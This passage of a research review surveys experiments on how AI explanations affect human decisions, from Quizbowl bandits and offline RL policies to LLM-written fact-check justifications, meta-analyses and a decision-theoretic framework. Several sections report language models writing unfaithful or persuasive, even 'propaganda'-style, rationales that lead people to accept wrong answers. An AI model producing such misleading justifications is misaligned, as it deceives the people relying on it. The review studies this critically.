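The adaptive displays described so far follow rules that researchers wrote in advance. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) instead had an algorithm learn from each player's results which explanations to show. They used Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear or read a question word by word, from hardest clue to easiest, and interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer.

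Every player could see the AI's current best guess. The algorithm decided what to add:

- the AI's five most probable answers with their confidence
- four similar questions from its training data
- highlighted words in the question, in those similar questions or in both
- a colour signal that recommended answering now or waiting

Some highlights make sense only with the similar questions, which leaves 20 possible combinations.

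Choosing among them is a contextual bandit problem. Before each question, the algorithm receives information about the situation, called the context, and picks one combination. It then receives data on how well the player does with that combination, but not on how they would have done with another. Always picking whatever has worked best so far may overlook a better combination that has hardly been tried, while experimenting too much gives players poor help.

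Feng and Boyd-Graber used LinUCB, an algorithm that handles this by giving a bonus to uncertain options. For each combination a, it calculates

predicted score(a) + α × uncertainty(a)

and shows the combination with the highest total. The predicted score is a weighted sum of features of the context, such as the player's accuracy so far, the gap in confidence between the AI's top guesses and the share of words highlighted. Uncertainty is high for combinations that the algorithm has rarely tried in similar contexts, and α sets how much it explores.

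The score was expected wins, which gives more credit for earlier correct answers. A correct answer counts 0.3 halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end. An explanation can therefore raise the score by getting people to answer sooner, even if they don't answer more questions correctly.

Twenty crowdworkers played 60 questions each, and 20 experienced players played a 144-question tournament. Both groups had more expected wins with the learned selection than with any other display, including one that showed every explanation and one that picked combinations at random. With the learned selection, the experienced players also did better than the AI playing alone, and their lead over the display with every explanation grew as the game went on. The crowdworkers using the learned selection did about as well as the AI alone and only slightly better than with every explanation.

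These gains are uncertain. Feng and Boyd-Graber present them as rising curves of total expected wins, with no significance test. The crowdworkers were divided among five displays, which means four people per display if they were split evenly, so one good trivia player could raise a group's average considerably.

The results also don't show whether the selection beat the best fixed display. Showing everything was a reasonable comparison, because an earlier experiment by the same researchers had found it the most effective for accuracy. But they tested few of the 20 combinations as fixed displays. For the experienced players, the algorithm eventually favoured question highlights, then similar questions, then the list of alternatives. If one ranking suits most players, a designer could show everyone the top one or two explanations and might not need an algorithm. This ranking took about 60 questions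 to emerge, as many as a crowdworker played in the whole experiment.

An algorithm that learns from results will also choose whatever raises the score, regardless of why it does. The AI was far better at the game than unaided crowdworkers, so, as on the hotel reviews, agreeing with it more often would have raised their score. In a preprint of the paper, Feng and Boyd-Graber warn that such explanations could equally well be regarded as persuasion or even deception. They argue that their players did more than obey, because players who saw only the colour signal did worse than the AI alone. That shows people did not copy the signal perfectly, but it gives little evidence of why the other displays worked.

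### A policy that knows when the AI is wrong

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest gains from changing the display. Participants read about a fictional person and decided which of two sets of exercises suited that person better. For each question, a learned policy chose whether to offer nothing, an explanation alone, or a recommendation with an explanation, shown either immediately or on request.

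Reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns a high reward over a series of choices. The offline version learns from existing data, so nobody is exposed to its early mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues first collected answers from 142 people who received the four kinds of support more or less at random. They then defined 64 possible situations based on the topic of the question, the person's initial knowledge, their results so far on that topic, their need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking) and whether the AI was right.

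The method, Q-learning, keeps a value Q(s, a) for each situation s and kind of support a. After each answer it updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward, α is the size of the step, and the term with γ adds the best value available in the next situation s′. To optimise accuracy, the researchers set r to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and set γ to 0. The next situation then drops out, and Q(s, a) moves towards the share of correct answers that people gave with that support in that situation. The resulting policy just picks the support with the highest value.

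Each of the 142 people gave 24 assisted answers, which left an average of only about 13 answers for each combination of situation and support. Even so, the policy mostly showed the recommendation and explanation when the AI was right and gave no help when it was wrong.

In an experiment with 316 new participants, people with this policy were significantly more accurate than people who always saw both the recommendation and the explanation, whether they were low (p = 0.01) or high (p = 0.0003) in need for cognition. Those high in need for cognition reached 75% accuracy with the policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI, which is complementary performance. In a second experiment with 964 people, the policy also beat a display that always gave an explanation without a recommendation and one that chose the support at random.

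The policy therefore beat both fixed displays in the tests, but it used information that no real system has. Its inputs included whether each recommendation was right, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. There were only two sets of exercises to choose from, so a system that could detect that its recommendation was wrong could simply recommend the other set.

On the beer reviews, people would average 97% accuracy if they followed the AI on the 42 reviews where it was right and decided alone, with 82% accuracy, on the 8 where it was wrong. This requires knowing whether the AI is right. When the same strategy relied on the AI's calibrated confidence instead, it gave 89%. A fair test of the exercise policy would give it only the AI's confidence and compare it with a fixed display that also shows people that confidence.

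Even with perfect information about the AI, the policy did not help participants as much as it could have. Someone who followed every correct recommendation and had 59% accuracy on the remaining questions would have reached 88%. The group that reached 75% must have rejected many correct recommendations, without knowing that the policy had removed most of the incorrect ones.

Adapting explanations to the person seems to have contributed little to accuracy. The policies for people high and low in need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking) did not differ significantly when the goal was accuracy (p = 0.10). They did differ when the goal was to teach people the task (p = 0.002), and the policy for people low in need for cognition more often gave explanations without a recommendation. In the first experiment, this group learned more from the policy designed for learning than from the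 one designed for accuracy (p = 0.02), but the second experiment did not confirm this.

In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should accommodate differences in how much detail people want and how much control they like to keep. This is a design proposal, and they do not test whether people make better decisions when a display suits their preferences.

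## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its recommendation in ordinary sentences. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, a person had to write the arguments for the law-school questions, but current models can produce such text for any case in seconds. Unlike highlighted words, a written explanation can connect facts, cite sources and address objections, but it reads just as smoothly when the answer is wrong.

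A language model writes roughly one word at a time, and each word depends on all the text before it. If a prompt asks for the answer first and the reasons afterwards, the written reasons cannot have produced the answer, because they came after it. The model could have written equally fluent reasons for a different answer.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* shows how loosely a language model's reasons can be connected to its answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted whether people in census data earned more than $108,000 a year in today's money and explained each prediction. It was given three prompts that differed only in the style of explanation they asked for. For 56 of 58 people, the prediction was the same with all three prompts, but the reasons changed. For example, GPT-4o predicted that a 28-year-old manager who worked 28 hours a week earned more than $108,000.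 In the neutral explanation, it wrote that these hours were less than full-time but that managers often receive bonuses and stock options. In the most persuasive one, it called the short hours "a strategic choice". It is unlikely that both explanations describe how GPT-4o reached its prediction.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls an explanation plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Both LIME's highlights and written explanations can be unfaithful, but LIME measures how the model's output changes when words are removed, while a written explanation involves no such measurement unless the designer adds one. A written explanation can still improve a decision by mentioning a relevant fact that the reader had missed. But it cannot reliably expose a fault in the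 model's reasoning, because that reasoning may not appear in the text.

### One side, both sides or the sources themselves

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of these displays. Participants judged whether claims such as "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons" were true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half of the claims were false.

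For each claim, a search program found the ten most relevant paragraphs of Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, used these paragraphs to generate a short explanation of whether the claim was true. Its answers were correct for 78% of the 200 claims. For the two-sided display, it generated one text arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false. Sixteen people used each display, and each person judged 20 claims.

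| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 73% | 2.5 |
| Explanation of the AI's answer | 87% | 35% | 74% | 1.0 |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% | about 69% | – |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% | 2.7 |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 78% | – |

(The overall figures marked "about" follow from the accuracy formula with a = 0.78.)

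People took only two-fifths as long with the explanation as with the paragraphs. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, but they made different mistakes. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they trusted the AI because they knew nothing about the topic.

Compared with a one-sided explanation, arguments for both answers raised people's accuracy by 21 points where GPT-3.5 was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where it was right. The same trade-off appeared with photographs of birds from five species. If people behaved the same way at other levels of AI accuracy, the one-sided explanation would be better than arguments for both answers when the AI was right on more than 60% of claims, and better than the paragraphs when it was right on more than about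 70%. Newer models would probably be right more often than GPT-3.5, which favours one-sided explanations, but their explanations might also be more convincing when they are wrong.

Two-sided text can be hard to use. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote text for and against the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The supporting text repeated that he ranked third, "according to the evidence from Wikipedia", and the opposing text correctly gave his rank as fifth. A reader who sees both texts but not the article cannot tell which number is wrong.

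When participants explained their decisions, their most common reason was that one side seemed more convincing (41.8% of explanations). In another 26.9%, both texts supported the same answer, even though GPT-3.5 had been prompted to argue for opposite ones, and participants adopted that answer. GPT-3.5's failure to argue a weak case gave them a useful clue, which they would not get from a model that could argue either side competently.

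Adding the explanation to the paragraphs did not significantly improve on the paragraphs alone. Si and colleagues conclude that the combination offers no added benefit, but 16 people per display are too few to establish this. Even for overall accuracy, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 8 points, and the combination did about 4 points better in this sample. The finding about over-reliance is more secure, because people shown two-sided text did 21 points better when GPT-3.5 was wrong, with a margin of error of about 17 points. That effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

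For 18.5% of the claims, the paragraphs lacked at least one sentence needed to settle the question because the search had missed it. GPT-3.5 was right on 67.6% of these claims, compared with 80.4% of the others. About 12 of its 44 errors were therefore on claims for which people reading the paragraphs also lacked the full evidence, so their 54% accuracy on the AI's errors partly reflects the quality of the search.

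### Neutral and persuasive wording

If fluent text makes people accept wrong answers, less persuasive text might do less harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested this with 320 people. Half of them predicted incomes from the census data, and the other half predicted whether high-school students would pass a class. Each task had four groups of 40. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and the others also saw explanations, which were neutral for one group, persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. The prompt for the extremely persuasive explanations specified "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". Everyone made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

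The researchers preregistered the predictions that more persuasive text would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. Neither prediction came true. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), but the extremely persuasive text increased agreement less than the neutral explanation did. The extremely persuasive text about the 28-year-old manager opens with "Ladies and gentlemen" and describes her wielding her degree "like a sword of triumph", and participants may have found such writing ridiculous.

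Even the "neutral" explanations supported GPT-4o's prediction. The one for a student whom GPT-4o expected to pass cited the student's good attendance, study habits and health, and concluded that these factors made success likely. All three styles were one-sided and differed only in how forceful they were. The experiment's results therefore suggest that people respond more to whether they are given reasons than to the tone of those reasons.

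An exploratory analysis separated right predictions from wrong ones. With every display, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and the gap was clearest among those who saw no explanation. Explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions by at least as much as agreement with right ones. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases. If people follow such an AI 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by only 2 points. With 80 people per display across both tasks, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a 2-point change, but a large benefit or loss is unlikely.

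Some weaker evidence also counts against persuasive explanations. The share of people who were more accurate than GPT-4o was 30.0% with the prediction alone, 31.2% with the neutral explanation, 22.5% with the persuasive one and 23.8% with the extremely persuasive one, but the differences were not significant. People shown the extremely persuasive explanation also took longer to decide after the text had finished appearing. The researchers do not expect a newer model to change the results, because the same prompts later produced explanations with similar differences in persuasiveness from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

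Persuasive text can also make professionals agree with an AI more often without improving their decisions. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a field experiment by Lane and colleagues on people who screen new ideas. Screeners who saw only the AI's recommendations made better decisions than those working alone. Screeners who saw the same recommendations with written justifications followed the AI more often but did no better than those working alone.

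*Innovating with Generative AI* concludes that withholding the justification is the cleanest choice for such screening. As in the census experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, comparing each group with unaided people does not establish this. Screeners followed the AI more often when they saw a justification than when they saw only the recommendation. If the justification made their decisions worse than the recommendation alone did, and they simply accepted or rejected each idea, over half of the additional agreement must have been with wrong recommendations.

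### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Two later experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* show that the outcomes for right and wrong AI recommendations vary with the task. In both, the researchers chose ten difficult items so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

In the first experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. Each student worked in one of five conditions, which were no AI, a prediction alone, or a prediction with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, made the predictions shown with written explanations. DCNet, a neural network trained for these puzzles, made those shown with heatmaps or probabilities. The group that saw only predictions received five from each model.

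In the second experiment, 80 students answered LSAT questions with predictions from ChatGPT-5. When the AI was wrong, they had to reject its answer and also find the correct one. The table shows accuracy on both tasks.

| Task and display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, no AI | – | – | 24.6% |
| Puzzles, prediction and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, prediction and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
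| LSAT, prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, prediction and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, prediction and human-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Accuracy on the puzzles was between 53.5% and 60.5% with each of the four displays that included a prediction, far above unaided accuracy, and the four did not differ significantly. When Claude was wrong, people who read its explanations found the right answer only one time in six, less than half as often as people who saw probabilities did when DCNet was wrong. But the differences between displays on the AI's errors fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

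This sample is too small to show that explanations are useless for such puzzles. With 20 people per display and ten puzzles each, the margin of error for overall accuracy is about 10 points. The comparison between displays is also confounded, because the researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each display to match the errors of the model behind it. The probabilities may have looked better than the text because DCNet's errors were easier to notice than Claude's.

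In the earlier experiment in the same work, explanations did not improve accuracy beyond the prediction, but the students' confidence in their own answers rose after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale (p = 0.010). The prediction had not raised their confidence.

On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points compared with the prediction alone (p < 0.001). They helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so more frequent agreement with the AI cannot fully explain the gain. People with these explanations were 12.5 points more accurate than the AI. No group answered without AI help, so the experiment cannot strictly establish complementary performance, although people who saw only the prediction were right less than half the time.

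A difference of 24 points is large enough to believe even with 20 people per group, but its cause is less clear. The human-written explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment and argue for a single answer, whereas ChatGPT-5 was prompted to comment briefly on each of the four answers. If participants saw all four comments, the benefit may come from having reasons to compare the options rather than from the quality of the writing. A comment on the correct answer could help people even when ChatGPT-5 had chosen a different one. Showing participants only ChatGPT-5's argument for its chosen answer would separate the effect of the writing from the effect of seeing all four options discussed.

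The improvement on questions the AI got wrong is based on only four questions. The published analysis also gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy as for finding the right answer after an AI error, which suggests a misprint. The probabilities were of little use here because ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer.

### Explaining why the AI is unsure

An explanation can describe why the AI is uncertain about its answer instead of arguing for it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a fact-checking task. The 208 participants each evaluated eight claims from fact-checking websites. They saw a verdict and a certainty score from Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized open model, and could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on.

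One claim was that a windmill could "spin until it falls apart" without generating the energy that went into building it. The model classified this claim as false with 31% certainty. One group of participants saw only the verdict and the score. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, which said that the claim distorted a quotation about badly placed windmills. A third group instead read an explanation of the uncertainty, which listed the passages that contradicted the claim or agreed with it and stated whether each made the model more or less certain. This explanation was more likely to be faithful, because the researchers' method first identifies passages that influence the model's certainty and then has the model describe them.

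The certainty score came from the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how evenly the output was divided between "true" and "false". A certainty of 31% therefore does not mean that the verdict has a 31% chance of being right. With two possible verdicts, the one the model prefers should have a chance of at least 50%. Some participants may well have misread the score as a probability.

The researchers had first planned to ask whether each claim was true or false. In trial sessions, however, people concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI. In the final experiment, participants instead chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, with five minutes per claim. Choosing more research does not always mean believing that the AI is wrong, so these figures are a measure of reliance:

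| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Suitable choices overall | 68.7% | 68.3% | 69.6% |

The last row shows how often participants relied on the AI suitably, which means using a prediction that was right or declining one that was wrong. It is the average of those two rates because the AI was right on four of the eight claims.

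The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the prediction (p = 0.164). Whether the prediction was right or wrong, people who read an explanation of the uncertainty used it least and people who read an explanation of the verdict used it most. This looks like a small shift in general willingness to accept predictions. With about 70 people per group, the margin of error for wrong predictions is roughly 8 points, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of 7 points. The experiment was also limited to eight claims, and only two of them combined a wrong verdict with high certainty, the case in which an explanation of uncertainty helps least.

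Access to the documents may have reduced the effect of the explanations. Almost two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. Those without an explanation did so significantly more often (83%) than those with one (55% and 57%). Explanations therefore replaced some of the reading, but did not clearly increase over-reliance. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that evidence lets people judge an AI's output critically. But everyone had the documents, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without them.

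### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) varied the evidence and the AI's conclusions separately. Participants judged whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The researchers had trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. The displays showed different parts of this output.

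The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people were right on 75.1%. The researchers therefore gave people only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict. Its confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, and it was right on only 60.5% of these.

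Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, worked on the 280 difficult sentences. The figures below refer to those sentences. "AI right" means the fact-checker's verdict was right, even if the display did not show the verdict.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

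(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Quotations without a verdict helped people when the AI was right (p = 0.009) and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did much worse than they did unaided (p < 0.001). Also stating the AI's confidence did not prevent this, even though the confidence was low for all these sentences and the display included a warning that the verdict could be wrong.

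The quotations could still be relevant when the fact-checker drew the wrong conclusion from them. They may also have hinted at the verdict, as red and green words do, because the AI had selected them. But if people had mainly used the quotations to guess the verdict, their accuracy should have fallen where the verdict was wrong. Search results without selected quotations had almost no effect (68.7%), so the benefit seems to have come from selecting the useful passages.

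Another group saw two complete outputs, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Their accuracy averaged 64.9%, slightly below that of people with no help, and the display had no significant effect on accuracy either when the AI was right or when it was wrong. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people stopped reading. The researchers had also not trained the model to argue both sides.

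The case for showing only evidence is weaker than it appears from the table. The gain of 6 points over no help has a 95% interval from about 1 to 11 points (p = 0.023), and it was one of nine comparisons with the same unaided group. If none of the displays had an effect, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be close to one in five. Participants also did not do significantly better with the quotations alone than with the quotations, reasoning and a verdict. In a further comparison, where participants could earn a bonus for high accuracy, the quotations added only 3.5 points, which was not significant (p = 0.348), while reasoning and a verdict still made people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong.

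The advantage of the quotations would also depend on choosing difficult cases. People shown the verdict were 7 points more accurate than those shown the quotations when the AI was right, but 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to easier sentences, the verdict would be the better choice wherever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some displays with more of the AI's output worked better when the AI was more confident, but on those sentences the AI alone did better still.

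This division of work achieved complementary performance. When the AI decided the cases where it was confident and a majority vote of unaided people decided the other 280, accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone (p = 0.012). When the voters had seen the quotations, accuracy was 91.3%. Practice may explain some of the additional 2 points, because the unaided votes came from the first round, while the group with quotations could include people who had taken part before.

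A later round of experiments makes that more likely. In that round, individuals without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, and dividing the work between them and the AI gave 90.3% accuracy. Among these practised participants, quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences (p = 0.647). Showing the quotations with the AI's verdict and confidence significantly lowered accuracy compared with no help (p = 0.004).

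The division of labour may also help less on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgments across several kinds of task improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 points. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the items.

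## How much an explanation could have helped

On average across many experiments, adding an explanation to an AI recommendation has done little to improve people's decisions. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found that people did better with an explained recommendation than alone, but no better than with the recommendation by itself. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, similarly found that AI support with explanations improved performance on classification tasks, but that the explanations were not the decisive reason.

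Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each effect size compares people using AI with a baseline. Many experiments contributed several, so 370 is not the number of studies, although Guo and colleagues cite it as such. The measure is Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of individual scores:

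g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. The pooled values, with 95% intervals, were:

| | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of people and AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Without an explanation | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

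Explanations made no significant difference in either column. People's accuracy on Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so a gap of 0.03 in g would be less than 0.2 points on that task. If the two rows were independent, the average effect of explanations could still be anywhere from a loss of about 1.1 points to a gain of about 0.8 on that scale. The rows also come partly from different experiments, and the experiments with explanations may have used harder tasks or weaker AI.

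The average combines gains and losses. Where people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two of the experiments on behaviour descriptions show both results, using AIs that were right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement.

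*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found a possible exception. When participants saw explanations and learned the right answer after each case, they tended to do better than either people or AI alone (g = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). Participants who saw explanations but didn't get this feedback did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11).

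Only 24 effect sizes combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment compared feedback with no feedback. This matters because Bansal and colleagues' study, one of the 74, raises the average for explanations with feedback even though its explanations had no detectable benefit. Its participants received feedback and beat the AI even without an explanation.

A newer meta-analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and code 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. The improvement over people working without AI was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). But this comparison between experiments was exploratory, and because the baseline was people without AI, the gain may only reflect more agreement with a strong AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

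An average effect near zero could mean that the explanations contained nothing people needed, or that they contained useful information that people failed to use. A designer would look for better explanations in the first case and teach people to use the existing ones in the second.

### What an ideal decision-maker would gain

Guo and colleagues separate these possibilities by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information. This decision-maker knows how often each answer is right for each possible display, and always picks the answer with the highest expected score.

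Let V be the information on display, s the true answer, a the chosen answer and u(a, s) the score, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ideal decision-maker's expected score is

R(V) = E_v [ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V = v] ]

The inner part is the best score available once V is known, and the outer E averages it over all cases. Somebody who knows only how common each answer is can do no better than

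R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

Now let X be the case itself, such as the text of a review, and H the decision that people make without the explanation. Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

- theoretical value = R(X) − R(∅)
- human-complementary value = R(X) − R(H)
- behavioural value = B − B₀

B is the average score of people who see the explanation, and B₀ is the average score of people who see everything except the explanation.

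The theoretical value is the most that any explanation could achieve by helping people use the text, so it is the same for every explanation. To compare particular explanations, Guo and colleagues calculate how much of each value the explanation Z supplies directly. Z is worth R(Z) − R(∅) by itself, and it can add R(H, Z) − R(H) to the decisions people already make.

An invented set of 100 hotel reviews shows how these quantities differ. Suppose two signs matter, whether the reviewer writes about things outside the hotel and whether the review lacks spatial detail:

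| Signs in the review | Deceptive | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Outside topic and no spatial detail | 45 | 5 |
| Outside topic only | 2 | 18 |
| No spatial detail only | 2 | 18 |
| Neither | 1 | 9 |

Half the reviews are deceptive, so the best accuracy possible without reading them, R(∅), is 50%. An ideal reader of the text calls a review deceptive only if it has both signs, and judges 45 + 18 + 18 + 9 = 90 out of 100 reviews correctly. The theoretical value is the difference between 90% and 50%, or 40 percentage points.

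A reader who notices only outside topics, and labels a review deceptive whenever it contains one, is right 74% of the time. That leaves a human-complementary value of 16 points. An explanation that points out missing spatial detail would also allow 74% accuracy by itself. Combined with the reader's own decision, it reveals both signs, so it can add the full 16 points. An explanation that points out outside topics is just as informative by itself but adds nothing to this reader's decision.

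If people shown the useful explanation reach 80% accuracy, its behavioural value is 6 of a possible 16 percentage points. The explanation already contains the information they need to gain the rest, so they would need help using it. Training would not help people shown the other explanation, because it lacks that information.

People sometimes know things that the AI does not. For example, a doctor can see the patient when the model has only the X-ray. If X covers only the model's data, R(X) is then too low a limit. Guo and colleagues suggest testing whether people's decisions improve on the ideal score from those data and, if they do, including the decisions when calculating the limit.

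### Why the explanation tells an ideal reader nothing new

In the example, somebody who makes perfect use of the text gains nothing from either explanation, because both signs are already there. Guo and colleagues prove that this holds for every explanation computed from the case and the AI's prediction ŷ:

R(X, ŷ, Z) = R(X, ŷ)

The proof rests on the fact that the text and the prediction determine the explanation. A given review with a given prediction always comes with the same highlights, whether the review turns out to be genuine or deceptive. Seeing them therefore cannot change the odds:

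P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

An explanation that leaves the ideal reader's odds unchanged also leaves the best answer and the score unchanged. The prediction is redundant for the same reason if the ideal reader sees everything the AI used. LIME's highlights vary a little because of random sampling, but this randomness is unrelated to whether the review is deceptive, so it adds no information. The result does not cover explanations that bring in outside evidence, such as quotations from a web search.

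Highlights can therefore help only if people use the text imperfectly, which is a reasonable assumption. A person may miss that a review never describes the room, and a highlight can make such evidence quicker to find. Another person may understand the evidence but choose inconsistently when tired or hurried, and can use the explanation to check whether the AI's answer makes sense.

But an explanation can help only people who already have some relevant knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how fake reviews differ from genuine ones cannot tell whether the word "chicago" is a good reason for suspicion. Guo and colleagues conclude that such a person needs direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the AI is right. Consistent with this, Lai and Tan's untrained participants benefited only slightly from highlights without a label.

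A designer can calculate the theoretical value before recruiting anyone. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with chest X-rays and a decision about whether to order a biopsy for heart disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and not doing one always scores 0.5. Perfect use of the patient data would raise the score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so explanations had some potential to improve decisions.

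Similar past patients were more informative on their own than highlights from LIME or SHAP, another attribution method. None of these explanations added much to the human decisions. But the researchers had no record of the actual biopsy decisions, so they used a rule-based program to infer them from radiology reports.

### Fake reviews and sentiment compared

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment and to Bansal and colleagues' two sentiment tasks. Their analysis did not include the later hotel-review experiments, so the results do not cover signed highlights or guidelines.

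On the hotel reviews, all three displays raised accuracy compared with the predicted label alone:

| Display added to the label | Measured gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Heatmap | 10 (7 to 13) |
| Two similar reviews | 8 (4 to 11) |
| Random heatmap | 7 (3 to 10) |

An ideal observer who knew only the decisions people made with the label would score about 10 points above guessing, a fifth of the theoretical value, which left plenty of room for improvement. The heatmap and the similar reviews each supplied 40% to 50% of the theoretical value alone, and 26% to 39% of the human-complementary value. Guo and colleagues estimate that the heatmap could have improved decisions by roughly 15% over the label alone, and the similar reviews by roughly 10%. If these are percentage points, people achieved two-thirds of the possible gain with the heatmap and four-fifths with the similar reviews.

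The random heatmap's gain of 7 points makes this success harder to interpret. The behavioural value measures how much a display helps but not why. Part of the real heatmap's gain may therefore also come from people following the AI more often, as their agreement rates suggested.

The label was the largest source of unused information. People who saw only the label would have gained 25 points of accuracy by always following it, while the heatmap could have added 15 points.

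The sentiment results look quite different. The table gives the change in accuracy from the confidence baseline, in percentage points:

| Display | Book reviews | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Explain-Top-1 | 1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Explain-Top-2 | 0 (−1 to 1.4) | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| Adaptive explanation | 1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Passages chosen by a person | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

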